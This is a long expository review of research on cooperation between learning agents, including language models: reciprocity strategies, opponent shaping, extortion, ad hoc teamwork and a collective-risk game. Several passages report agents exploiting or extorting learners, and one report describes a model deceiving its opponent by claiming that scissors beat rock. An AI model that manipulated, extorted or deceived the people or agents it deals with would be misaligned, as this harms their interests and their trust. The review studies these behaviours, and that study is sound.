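In ordinary Pong, the two conditional strategies perform about equally well. The small difference in safety means little, because Lerer and Peysakhovich had earlier measured a safety score of −1 for approximate Markov tit-for-tat, using the same 18 pairs of trained networks. The outcome-based rule needs much less computation, since the agent doesn't have to simulate the effects of individual moves.

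The outcome-based rule fails in the risky version. An agent is more likely than not to lose nothing from the first six goals it concedes, so its rewards give no sign that the counterpart is defecting. The games lasted 1,000 steps, which was too short for the losses to average out. Against an agent using this rule, a counterpart earned 5.7 points more by defecting than by cooperating. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat responds to a move's expected effects, which are the same in both versions.

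Peysakhovich and Lerer distinguish between judging outcomes and judging intentions. They illustrate the difference with an experiment in which one person chooses between two dice to decide how to split some money. One die usually gives an even split and the other usually gives an unfair one. If someone picks the fair die and it happens to give an unfair split, an outcome-based agent treats that person as a defector, while an intention-based agent looks at which die the person chose. People in the experiment relied heavily on the outcome of the throw.

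"Intention" here means only the expected effect of a move, so both strategies judge a counterpart by the consequences of its moves. The outcome-based agent uses actual consequences and the other uses expected ones, as in the example of Alice and the bus ticket.

To judge a counterpart's moves by their expected effects, an agent must see the moves, which is impossible in Fishery, and estimate their effects accurately. In risky Pong, two copies of approximate Markov tit-for-tat averaged −3.6 points each, compared with −0.2 for two copies of the outcome-based rule. A likely reason is that rare, large losses make the simulated estimates noisy, so the agents detect defection that did not happen.

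### Inferring a counterpart's motives

An agent can go further and ask what kind of motive would explain the counterpart's moves. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built such an agent, the *Bayesian Reciprocator*. Unlike an agent using either of the 2017 strategies, it chooses each action by maximising a utility function:

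$$U_i = R_i + \sum_{j \neq i} B_{ij} R_j$$

Here *R<sub>i</sub>* is the agent's own payoff, *R<sub>j</sub>* is counterpart *j*'s payoff, and *B<sub>ij</sub>* is the probability the agent assigns to *j* sharing its kind of utility function. The agent values each counterpart's payoff in proportion to its confidence that the counterpart is also a reciprocator.

Suppose Bob, a reciprocator, can give up 1 point to give Alice 3. He initially believes there is a 50 per cent chance that Alice is also a reciprocator, so giving is worth −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 and keeping the point is worth 0. Bob therefore gives, but he would stop if his estimate of that chance fell below one third.

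Bob updates that belief by Bayes' rule, allowing for occasional mistakes. If he thinks Alice is otherwise equally likely to be selfish or an unconditional altruist, and the error rate is 2.5 per cent, the formula gives these beliefs:

| What Alice does | Reciprocator | Selfish | Altruist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Refuses to give, unprovoked | 2.5% | 96.3% | 1.2% |
| Refuses after Bob has refused | 66.4% | 33.2% | 0.4% |
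| Gives after Bob has refused | 2.5% | 1.2% | 96.3% |

If Alice refuses to cooperate with Bob, her refusal is strong evidence of selfishness when it is unprovoked, but mild evidence of reciprocity when Bob has refused first. To tell the two apart, Bob has to work out what Alice believes about him, which depends on what she thinks he believes, and so on. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues end this regress by assuming that players who have seen the same events know that they have, and draw the same conclusions.

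### Tournaments with changing games

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the agent in simulated evolution. In a population of ten, players repeatedly copied the types of more successful players and occasionally changed type at random. A program randomly drew each game's number of players, options and payoffs, so no two games were the same. Tit-for-tat can't be applied to these games because no option has a label such as "cooperate".

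Selfish players dominated when each pair met only once or twice, but reciprocators became the most common type when pairs met three or more times. In nine-round interactions, reciprocators outcompeted selfish players as long as players made mistakes less than 30 per cent of the time.

Reciprocators could succeed even when no pair met twice, provided that enough players saw how others behaved. Under these conditions, they coped with error rates above 20 per cent in carrying out actions, but selfish players took over once 7.5 per cent of observations were wrong. Wrong observations do more damage because players who have seen different things still assume they share the same evidence.

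In one study of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation among tit-for-tat, more forgiving variants and several other fixed strategies broke down completely at error rates above 10 per cent. With reciprocators in the population, cooperation survived at two to three times that rate.

The tournaments did not test the agent against unknown types, because its initial beliefs covered every type in the competition. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake a reciprocator's behaviour without adopting it. That holds for imitation that never stops, but a fraudster needs to imitate a reciprocator only until the stakes are high.

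This agent, too, is lenient towards a counterpart with a long record of cooperating. If Bob is 99 per cent sure that Alice is a reciprocator and sees a 1 per cent chance that she is selfish, one unprovoked refusal lowers his confidence that she is a reciprocator only to about 56 per cent, and he keeps giving. The agent also treats altruists badly. Once Bob is confident that Alice would give no matter what he did, he puts almost no weight on her payoff and free-rides on her.

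### Teaching a counterpart to cooperate, or to submit

If a counterpart learns, an agent can also try to influence what it learns, which researchers call *shaping*. In the game Coins, Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a selfish learner against a player with a fixed strategy. The learner came to exploit a player that always cooperated, but it learned to cooperate with one that used approximate Markov tit-for-tat, because cooperating brought it more reward.

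An agent can also teach a learner to accept a bad bargain. William Press and Freeman Dyson described *extortion* strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in 2012. One such agent cooperates with probability 8/9 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after it alone cooperated, 1/3 after only the counterpart cooperated, and never after mutual defection. With Axelrod's payoffs, a counterpart that always cooperates averages 2.25 points per round, while the extortioner averages 3.5. A counterpart that always defects soon averages 1, so a selfish learner does better by cooperating.

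One language model can exploit another by influencing how it learns. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of a small model, the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When both learned from their own rewards, they ended up defecting against each other and earning 1 point each per round. The researchers then let one copy, the shaper, plan across several of the other's learning updates. The shaper averaged 3.96 points per round and its counterpart 0.10. The counterpart would have earned at least 1 point per round by always defecting, so learning left it worse off than following that fixed rule would have.

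The shaper's goals determined whether its influence was harmful. When the researchers rewarded it most for mutual cooperation, the pair cooperated and the counterpart earned 2.86. But they rejected a version that rewarded the shaper for the sum of both payoffs, because in that game's equilibrium the shaper cooperates while its counterpart defects. An impartial agent is easy to exploit because it prefers to cooperate even with a defector.

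### Why mutual extortion can end in cooperation

Two agents that can each extort a learner may push each other into cooperating. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) analyses how this happens in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that anticipates how ordinary learners will learn discovers that it can extort them, which gets it out of mutual defection. When two such agents meet, each tries to extort the other, and both come to cooperate more. The group has to contain both kinds of counterpart, as agents that met only others like themselves stayed stuck in mutual defection.

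The same agents also learned to cooperate in a simplified version of the game Clean Up, where players pick apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river. They shared the cleaning more fairly with each other than agents using earlier methods did. When playing with an ordinary learner, they left most of the cleaning to it.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) showed that agents can learn to cooperate with strangers without being exploited, even with no built-in assumption about how others learn. The agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. They played half their games against another learning agent and half against a randomly generated strategy that reacted only to the previous round, and they were not told which they faced. One version used a learned model to predict the game 15 rounds ahead and favoured moves with higher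 predicted rewards, so it was fully consequentialist.

Agents trained in this mixture came to cooperate with each other. The researchers traced the process in stages:

1. Agents trained only against random strategies learned to identify an opponent during play and adjust to it.
2. New agents trained against these adaptable agents learned to extort them.
3. When two extortioners trained against each other, each drew the other towards cooperation, first within single games and then in their lasting habits.

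Removing the random strategies from training led to mutual defection, as did telling the agents at the start of each game whom they were playing. An agent that already knows its opponent has no need to adjust during play, so the other agent cannot shape how it adjusts.

The method was not fully reliable. With a simpler learning algorithm, some pairs of extortioners moved towards cooperation but later fell back into mutual defection. The agents also trained against a narrow range of strangers, whose strategies reacted only to the last round. Such a strategy can't play honestly for five rounds in order to cheat in the sixth, so the training did not prepare the agents for a patient fraudster.

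### Reciprocity in language models

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained language models to reciprocate directly. Ordinary reinforcement learning made models from several families greedy, even those that began by cooperating. The researchers therefore used a method called *Advantage Alignment*. An *advantage* measures how much better a move turns out than expected. Ordinary training reinforces the agent's moves in proportion to its own advantage *A*<sup>1</sup>, while Advantage Alignment uses

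$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t$$

where *A*<sup>2</sup> is the counterpart's advantage, γ gives recent rounds more weight and β sets the strength of the added term. If the agent has recently done better than expected, training reinforces moves that help the counterpart. If it has done worse, training reinforces moves that hurt the counterpart.

In one of their games, two players exchange messages and then divide some coins, which are worth ten times as much to one player as to the other. The average payoffs per round were:

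| Pairing | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator and greedy agent | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Two greedy agents | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and greedy agent | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The Advantage Alignment agents gave up some of the gains from full cooperation but lost little to greedy counterparts. Piche and colleagues then trained new agents to exploit a fixed opponent. The agent trained against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which ran with little reasoning, succeeded, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock in the part of the game that decides who values the coins more. When the fixed opponent was an Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate.

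Training still failed in two of eight runs, which ended in greedy play, and in all three attempts with a different model, Olmo 3. The method also requires access to the counterpart's rewards during training, though not afterwards. A designer can provide them in a simulation, but not for strangers on the internet.

### Partners that defeat every learner

No learning method can guarantee good cooperation with every partner that adapts. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, begin with a simple case in which Alice must match Bob's choice:

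| | Bob plays 1 | Bob plays 2 | Bob plays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice plays 1** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Alice plays 2** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Bob might start with 1 and switch permanently to the safe option if Alice ever plays 2, or he might start with 2 and switch if she ever plays 1. Alice could earn 2 a round if she knew which strategy he was using. Since her first move may make him switch permanently, the most she can guarantee is an average of 1.5 a round, by picking 1 or 2 at random and playing it every time.

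The problem remains even if no partner holds a permanent grudge. Loftin and Oliehoek consider partners against whom Alice's earlier actions don't affect her long-run average payoff if she then repeats one action forever. They prove that in some games with three or more actions, whatever learning method Alice uses, at least one such partner keeps her average below what she would get by always playing the best single action. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the shortfall can be close to 1/18 in a game with three actions and approaches 1/2 as the number of actions grows.

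Such a partner keeps increasing how long Alice must stick to an action before he responds, so she never finds out what she would have earned by persisting. Bob can do this without malice, simply by playing the best response to Alice's past average. If she has played 1 for a thousand rounds, she must then play 2 for more than a thousand rounds before he follows. To avoid this result, Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that a partner adapts only in ways that are rational given the shared goal.

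## How well do agents work with strangers whose abilities or goals differ from their own?

Alice and Bob wanted the same result in the matching game, but Alice had trouble predicting how Bob would adapt. The field of *ad hoc teamwork* studies how agents can work toward a shared goal with teammates they have never met, without prior coordination. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), Stone, Kaminka and colleagues challenged AI researchers to build an agent that works well in such a team, on tasks to which every member can contribute. Their example is a cyclist who falls and is badly hurt in a foreign park. Several passers-by rush over, but they don't all speak the same language, and nobody knows who has a phone, who has first-aid training or who can run fast.

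The passers-by have different abilities, but all of them want only to help the cyclist. Because they share this aim, they have no incentive to free-ride, just as players in the public goods game have none if they all aim to maximise the group's total.

Later definitions relax the assumption slightly. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, let teammates have goals of their own as long as these don't conflict with the common task. For example, a footballer who is paid for scoring may dribble when a pass looks better, but still wants the team to win. Most experiments give everyone the same reward, so they provide little evidence about partners who gain by letting others do the work.

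### Training with a population of strangers

Programs that learn a task together often settle on arbitrary conventions that fail with other partners. The standard remedy is to build a varied population of teammates, train a single agent with partners drawn from it, and then test the agent with partners it has never met.

Researchers build the population of teammates in several ways. *Fictitious co-play* runs the same training from different random starting points and saves copies of the agents along the way, so that the teammates include beginners as well as experts. *BRDiv* searches for teammates that each require a different best response.

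The choice of population also determines what "unseen" means. In the test that Stone and colleagues proposed, the experimenter draws a competent team from a pool and replaces one random member with the agent. Two agents take turns as the replacement in many such teams. The one with the higher total score is the better teammate for that pool, but a different pool could reverse the ranking.

In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately tested agents with teammates very different from those in training. The agents trained with 80 teammates that had learned by trial and error, then were tested with teammates that followed hand-written rules. The two kinds typically chose different actions in more than half of the situations sampled. The agents scored moderately better with new teammates of the learned kind,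 which were also unseen in training but much less strange. As with a list of types, good results with the members of a training population give no assurance about a kind of partner that it omits.

### Equal computing budgets

Comparisons between training methods are hard to interpret if one method had more computing time or more careful tuning. *JaxAHT* (2026) introduces a software library fast enough for researchers to control for both. The library completes 300 training runs of one method in about two hours, compared with an estimated 202 hours for the older software.

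The comparison covered five tasks: two sizes of a foraging game, two kitchens from the game Overcooked, and a reduced version of the card game Hanabi. Methods that create their own teammates had 195 million steps of play, and methods that train an agent with a ready-made population of teammates had 30 million. The researchers doubled both budgets for the harder kitchen. They tried up to 140 settings of each method on each task, chose the best using a separate set of teammates, and then measured performance over five training runs.

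A low team score can result from a poor agent or a weak teammate, so *JaxAHT* divides each score by the highest known score with that teammate. A score of 30 counts as 0.75 if the highest known score is 40, and as 0.3 if it is 100. The researchers estimated the highest scores by training a specialist for each teammate, but some of the general agents beat the specialists, which means some estimates were too low.

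No method came first on every task. Fictitious co-play, one of the older and simpler methods, was among the three strongest overall. Explicitly modelling the teammate helped only in the kitchens, made little difference in foraging, and clearly lowered scores in Hanabi. *JaxAHT* suggests that this is because the kitchens require partners to take complementary roles, such as carrying onions and delivering dishes, so the best response changes sharply with the partner. In the other games, it suggests, an agent with a memory may pick up what it needs without a separate model, and training that model can interfere with earning reward.

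### Adapting from past games alone

Jing and colleagues asked whether an agent can adjust to a new partner without further training, using only the record of their games together. They tested two methods that had worked well for agents acting alone. *Algorithm Distillation* trains a model on the histories of other agents as they improve from beginner to expert, in the hope that it will learn to improve in the same way. The *Decision-Pretrained Transformer* learns to predict what an expert would do, given examples of play with the current partner. A third method, AMAGO, trains on the same records but aims directly at a high reward.

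All of them played a version of Overcooked in which each cook sees only part of the kitchen. The average scores were:

| Test | Algorithm Distillation | Decision-Pretrained Transformer | AMAGO | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New teammates, familiar kitchens | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| New teammates, new kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

The trained agents did little or no better than an agent acting at random, and they did worse in new kitchens. The first test changes only the teammate and the second also changes the kitchen, so working out how much the new kitchen hurt performance requires comparing scores from both tests.

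The average scores also don't show how much each agent contributed. With the most self-sufficient teammates, the random agent scored between 35 and 40 in four of the six familiar kitchens, because its partner could run the kitchen alone. With the least self-sufficient teammates, Algorithm Distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer both scored 0 in the same four kitchens. In a fifth, they scored −18.0 and −23.4 because delivering the wrong dish loses points, while the random agent scored 0. Shared reward removes the motive to free-ride, but an agent that contributes nothing still receives the full reward, and a designer who looks only at team scores may mistake it for a good teammate.

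The agents also didn't improve with experience of a partner, and their scores stayed roughly flat over 100 games. Showing them the partner's actions, enlarging the models and extending their memory to 10,000 steps brought modest gains at best. Weis and colleagues' agents did learn to identify opponents during play, but in the prisoner's dilemma, a simpler game with two moves and no need to navigate a kitchen. The failure here was found with particular methods in a single game with fixed partners, so it doesn't show that adapting from experience is impossible.

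### Estimating what a partner can do

A partner's limits can change what an agent should do even if both want the same thing. Stone and colleagues describe two agents taking turns to pull levers that pay random amounts. One can pull any of three levers and knows what each pays on average. The other can pull only the two worse levers, and picks whichever has paid best so far. The first agent may raise their joint earnings by giving up the best lever for a turn to show its partner which of the other two is better.

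In that example the agent knows its partner's limits. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, built an agent that has to infer them. It represents a partner as a list of abilities, each present or absent, such as being able to pick things up in the kitchen. After each shared task, it does the following:

1. It draws 500 possible lists of abilities at random.
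2. For each list, it works out how the two of them would have done the task if the partner had had exactly those abilities.
3. It keeps the lists whose predicted course of events is close to what happened.
4. It credits the partner with each ability that appears in more than half of the lists it has kept from all tasks so far.
5. It plans the next task on that basis, and carries out only its own part of the plan.

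Because the list describes the partner and not the task, the agent can reuse it when the task changes. The researchers first tested this in a simulated flat, where a robot tidied up alongside a simulated human and the list covered 20 abilities. Over five tasks, the errors in the list fell almost to zero. The share of the robot's actions that the human had to correct fell from about 75 per cent to below 30 per cent for a human with few limitations, and to below 5 per cent for one with many. A robot that always assumed the human had every ability never corrected its mistake, and one that assumed only the abilities it had seen the human use learned more slowly.

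In Overcooked, the agent still misjudged about a fifth of its partner's ten abilities after five tasks. It gave its partner fewer impossible jobs, but for two of the three kinds of partner it needed correcting almost as often as before. There are many good ways to run a kitchen, and an agent that knows which ones its partner can manage still doesn't know which one the partner will choose.

People's abilities are even harder to infer. Fifteen volunteers played 225 games with some of their abilities switched off, and the original method got between 46 and 75 per cent of the abilities wrong, depending on which ones were missing. An improved version, which compares the person's play with up to 50 plans for each list of abilities instead of one, cut the errors to between 27 and 39 per cent. But two of the three groups lacked three of the ten abilities, so assuming that everyone in those groups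 had all ten would have been wrong 30 per cent of the time, about as often as the improved method (29 and 27 per cent).

### Deciding whether to cooperate at all

Tisnikar and colleagues assume that both partners know and share the goal. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, drop that assumption. In one of their games, two agents move around a grid with a reward tile in each corner and another in the centre. A corner tile gives a reward of 1 only to agents that value it, and only if both agents occupy it. An agent can collect the centre tile's reward of 0.2 alone. Agents can't leave a reward tile once they reach it, so an agent that goes to a corner its partner doesn't want gets nothing. The agent sees a noisy signal of its partner's goals. In a second game, the agents forage for apples, oranges and plums, and each agent values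 only some of these fruits.

With the researchers' method, GRILL, an agent first learns how to pursue each goal by imitating recorded play, then learns by trial and error which goal to pursue with a given partner. They compared GRILL with a general-purpose learning method (PPO) and two methods that model the partner, using 20 training runs for each.

When the partners had at least one goal in common, all the methods did about equally well on the grid. When they had none, all did considerably worse, because the agents kept going to corners where nobody would join them. PPO chose the centre tile less than 30 per cent of the time, although it was the only tile that could give a reward. GRILL's lead was much larger in foraging, where over 90 per cent of the goals it pursued were both achievable and rewarding for it. However, it still cooperated too little there when the partner would have helped.

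Taylor-Davies and colleagues also tested a component that predicts the teammate's actions. Adding it to GRILL raised average reward in foraging by 5.5 per cent when the signal of the partner's goals was clear, by 95.2 per cent when it was very noisy and by 142.6 per cent when there was no signal. In the *JaxAHT* comparison, where everyone shared a reward, modelling the teammate had brought little or no benefit in foraging. The two experiments used different methods, but they suggest that modelling a counterpart helps most when the agent can't see what its partner wants.

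### One failure, two explanations

Taylor-Davies and colleagues varied the agents' goals but kept their abilities equal, and the other study did the reverse. An agent that meets a stranger may be unsure of both the stranger's goals and its abilities.

Suppose an agent can either carry a heavy crate with a partner, which is worth 1 to the agent, or pack a small parcel alone, which is worth 0.2. The agent thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the partner is able to lift the crate and a 50 per cent chance that the partner is willing, and it treats the two as independent. Trying to carry the crate is then worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is more than 0.2, so the agent should try. If the chance of willingness were 30 per cent, trying would be worth only 0.18 and the agent should pack the parcel, even though the partner is probably able to lift the crate.

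The agent takes hold of the crate, and the partner doesn't lift. If a partner who is able and willing always lifts, three explanations remain. The agent could tell them apart better by suggesting a light crate that anyone can carry:

| The partner is | At first | After the failure | If it lifts the light crate | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| able and willing | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| able but unwilling | 30% | 42.9% | 0% | 60% |
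| willing but unable | 20% | 28.6% | 100% | 0% |
| neither | 20% | 28.6% | 0% | 40% |

After the failure, the chance that the partner is able drops from 60 to 42.9 per cent, and the chance that it is willing drops from 50 to 28.6 per cent. The agent can no longer multiply the two to find the chance of moving the heavy crate on a second try, because that would give 12 per cent when the true chance is zero.

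The light crate separates the explanations because it demands less strength while leaving the partner's reasons for helping the same. If the partner lifts it, the problem was strength. If it doesn't, the agent knows that the partner is unwilling, and the probability that it is strong returns to 60 per cent. The agent could then learn about its strength by watching whether it lifts heavy crates for its own purposes. Even apart from the information it provides, the test is worthwhile if moving the light crate together is also worth 1, because a 28.6 per cent chance of 1 is better than a certain 0.2.

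An agent that considers only one explanation for its partner's behaviour will often be confident and wrong. If it assumes that its partner is willing to do a task, it will take inaction as a sign that the partner is unable. The tidying robot reasons this way. In the simulated flat, handling a bowl carries a penalty of 1 for the human and 4 for the robot, so the robot infers that a human who leaves the bowls to it probably can't handle them. It would draw the same conclusion about a human who just dislikes washing up, and would take over the bowls from then on. Tisnikar and colleagues recognise this ambiguity, giving the example of a person who leaves a robot to carry a bulky object, and propose estimating preferences alongside abilities in future work.

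Confusing a partner's inability with unwillingness matters most when rewards are not shared. An agent that helps partners who are unable but not those who are unwilling gives a free-rider a reason to feign inability. Repeated failure can't prove that a partner is unable, because it could be failing on purpose, though a single success proves that it is able. An agent can therefore judge a partner's ability better from tasks that benefit only the partner than from tasks where someone else will step in.

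### Clues in the manner of failing

Animal researchers have studied the ambiguity between unwilling and unable partners by holding the outcome fixed. In an experiment by Josep Call and colleagues, described in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, a person repeatedly passed food to a chimpanzee through a panel, then on some trials failed to. Sometimes the person was unwilling and teased the animal with the food or ate it, and sometimes the person was unable, for example because they clumsily dropped it. The researchers matched the movements of the food and the direction of the person's gaze as closely as they could, so that an animal judging only by results would have no reason to react differently. *Unwilling or unable?*, a study of dogs, uses the same contrast. Software could also use such clues if it records the attempt as well as the result. A partner that tries to lift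 a crate and drops it provides different evidence from one that never touches it, though a partner with something to gain can fake the effort.

Agents that share a language can also ask each other questions. *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (2026) tests agents whose decisions depend on facts scattered among colleagues, who may answer a different question, answer only in part or not reply at all. An agent can still get the missing facts by asking a well-aimed follow-up question. If a colleague answers a narrower question in full, it had the information all along, and the first question may have been too broad.

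Researchers who study the agents themselves can rule out some kinds of inability in advance. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested 19 language models and counted a failure in teamwork only if the model could solve the same task alone. In 46 per cent of the 5,415 such failures, the model showed that it recognised the problem, for instance by naming or questioning it, but then gave in or did not follow through. The true share may be higher, since a model can notice a problem without mentioning it. These results don't prove unwillingness, because standing up to a teammate may be a separate ability that solving a task alone doesn't test.

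## Do language-model agents adjust to free-riders and cooperators?

Language models working in teams often recognise a problem and then fail to act on it. The same gap appears in games, where a model may be able to say which action has the best predicted outcome and still choose another. This raises the question of whether a language model counts as a consequentialist agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as also using feedback from the world to adapt how it acts, and a model that behaves the same way whatever its counterparts do would not meet this definition either.

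*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tests five models for both failings across 3,950 games. In each game, an agent's best choice depends on how large a risk the group faces and on what the other players do.

### The collective-risk game

Six players each start with 40 units. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and then everyone sees what each player gave. If the pool reaches 120 by the end, the players keep what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys it all with probability *p*. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

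When *p* is zero, contributing to the pool protects no one. A player who gives 20 ends with 20, and a player who gives nothing ends with 40, whatever the others do. So neither caution nor concern for the group can justify contributing.

When there is a risk, the group can pay for safety, which leaves 20 each, or keep everything and gamble, which is worth 40(1 − *p*) each on average. Paying is better when

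$$20 > 40(1-p), \quad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

When the risk is 10 per cent, giving nothing is worth 36 and reaching the target is worth 20. When the risk is 90 per cent, giving nothing is worth only 4.

When the risk of loss is above 50 per cent, a selfish player needs to predict what the others will give. If the other five give 20 each, the sixth does best by giving the last 20 needed to reach the target. If the other five give nothing, the sixth cannot reach the target even by giving its maximum of 40, so anything it gives is wasted. Everyone giving 20 and everyone giving nothing are therefore both Nash equilibria. Below 50 per cent, the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute.

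### Contributions that ignore the risk

Huynh and colleagues chose one model from each of five companies, of the kind a business might use to run many agents at once. The results may therefore not carry over to the companies' most capable models. Six copies of each model played together at eleven levels of risk, with ten games at each level. The columns for each risk show the average contribution per player:

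| Model | No risk | 10% | 50% | 90% | Games reaching the target | Payoff per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.1 | 21.2 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 19.8 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 33.6 | 38.2 | 100% | 5.0 |
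| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 or 20 | 20 | | 25.5 |

Four of the five models contributed even when there was no risk of loss. The fifth, Luna, gave nothing at zero risk but about 20 at every other level, so it responded to the presence of risk but not to its size. By contrast, in the original experiment with people under these rules, half the groups reached the target when the risk was 90 per cent and none did when it was 10 per cent.

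The success rates don't show how much money the groups wasted. Gemini and Grok both reached the target in every game, but Grok's players kept a quarter as much money as Gemini's. On average, each Grok player paid another 13 units after the pool had reached 120. Qwen's players contributed too little. They gave 2 units in almost every round until the last, when 95 per cent of them gave nothing. Every Qwen group would have reached the target if each player had repeated its ninth move in the last round.

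The researchers also asked one player in each of 150 games whether giving 2 units every round and reaching the target earns more on average than giving nothing and missing it. They asked in separate calls, so the answers never entered the game. Claude was right all 90 times, Gemini 89 times and Luna 76 times. These three models mostly changed their answer as the risk rose, but the players asked contributed almost the same amount, 20.1 units at a risk of 10 per cent and 20.3 at 90 per cent. Qwen answered every time that giving nothing earned more, but the Qwen players who said so gave 18 units.

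A very cautious player could answer correctly and still contribute when the risk is low, because it might prefer a certain 20 to a 90 per cent chance of 40. Caution can't explain contributing at zero risk, where the choice is between a certain 20 and a certain 40. The question also supplied both outcomes, so a correct answer doesn't show that a model can work out how the other players would respond.

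Huynh and colleagues call the steady contribution a "default", by which they mean only a pattern of behaviour. A model that calculates the outcomes and ignores them would play the same way as one that never calculates them. Neither would be acting as a consequentialist agent, which bases its choice on the outcomes it forecasts.

### Telling the model what it wants

The original prompt did not specify the player's goal. It called the pool a "climate account", stated that the group "must" reach the target and included two hints at an equal split, so a model could reasonably have inferred that it was supposed to contribute.

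Removing the hints did not significantly reduce any model's average contribution. Qwen's rose from 18.4 to 34.8, which was enough to reach the target every time but cut its average payoff from 10.8 to 5.2. Neutral wording in place of the loaded terms also made little difference for most models. The big change came when the researchers added that only the player's own final cash mattered:

| Model | No risk, neutral wording | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
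|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Some of the pointless giving therefore seems to come from the models inferring an unstated goal. But stating the goal did not make most of them adjust their giving to the risk. Only Luna gave little at a risk of 10 per cent and a full share at 90 per cent. Claude and Gemini still gave about 20 units at 10 per cent. Qwen gave less at every risk level and never reached the target, so at 90 per cent it gave 10 units and got no protection. The researchers tried only one phrasing of the goal, and only with copies of the same model playing together. They did not test a prompt that told players to maximise the group's payoff.

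### Scripted partners

Huynh and colleagues tested whether the models respond to other players by grouping one model with five scripted partners. They showed the model its partners' past moves but did not tell it that the partners followed a script. Giving nothing is the best response to partners who never contribute, because the target is then out of reach. It is also the best response to partners who always give 4, because they reach the target by the sixth round without help.

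The table shows the model's average total contribution with the original prompt. The figures in brackets show how much of this it contributed after the outcome was settled, which usually happened after round six.

| Model | Partners give 0 | Partners give 2 | Partners give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 (0.1) | 21.1 | 15.3 (1.1) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.9 (0.2) | 20.0 | 10.9 (0.0) |
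| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 (0.0) | 20.0 | 4.5 (0.0) |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 (12.1) | 18.1 | 20.4 (8.1) |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 (11.1) | 29.9 | 32.9 (16.2) |

Claude, Gemini and Luna did adjust. With free-riders they limited their losses, and with generous partners they did some free-riding themselves. Their early contributions may have been sensible, since a player has to see a few rounds before it can tell what its partners are like. Once the outcome is settled, no belief about the partners can justify another payment, and these three models almost stopped paying. Qwen and Grok carried on, and Qwen gave much more to free-riders than to partners who paid their share. (The prompt did not display the running total, so some of the late payments may be arithmetic mistakes.)

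None of the models played like a consequentialist that could predict its partners accurately. The models contributed something in all 1,000 games with scripted partners. Their play was exactly optimal in only 186 games, and in each of those the best total contribution happened to be 20, the amount the models usually gave.

For every model except Grok, partner type explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in contributions, and risk explained at most 5 per cent. Risk would explain half for a player that always gave the best response. Grok's contributions depended mainly on its opening move, which it tended to repeat whatever its partners did.

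### One missed payment

The researchers also ran 1,500 games that each mixed two models. Groups made up only of Gemini players always reached the target, but groups with one Qwen player among the six reached it in only 11 of 30 games. They usually fell short because of the last round. If the pool stood at 108, every player had to give 2 more, but Qwen players gave nothing in 92 per cent of such cases.

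A Qwen player's first nine rounds give no more warning than the online fraudster's small orders did. The other players could protect themselves by giving slightly more than their share. Suppose the risk is 90 per cent, the pool stands at 108, and one player thinks there is a chance *q* that a partner will give nothing in the last round while the other four players give 2. If the player gives 2, it expects to keep 20(1 − *q*) + 2*q*. If it gives 4, it covers the possible shortfall and keeps 18 for certain. Giving 4 is therefore better when *q* exceeds one ninth.

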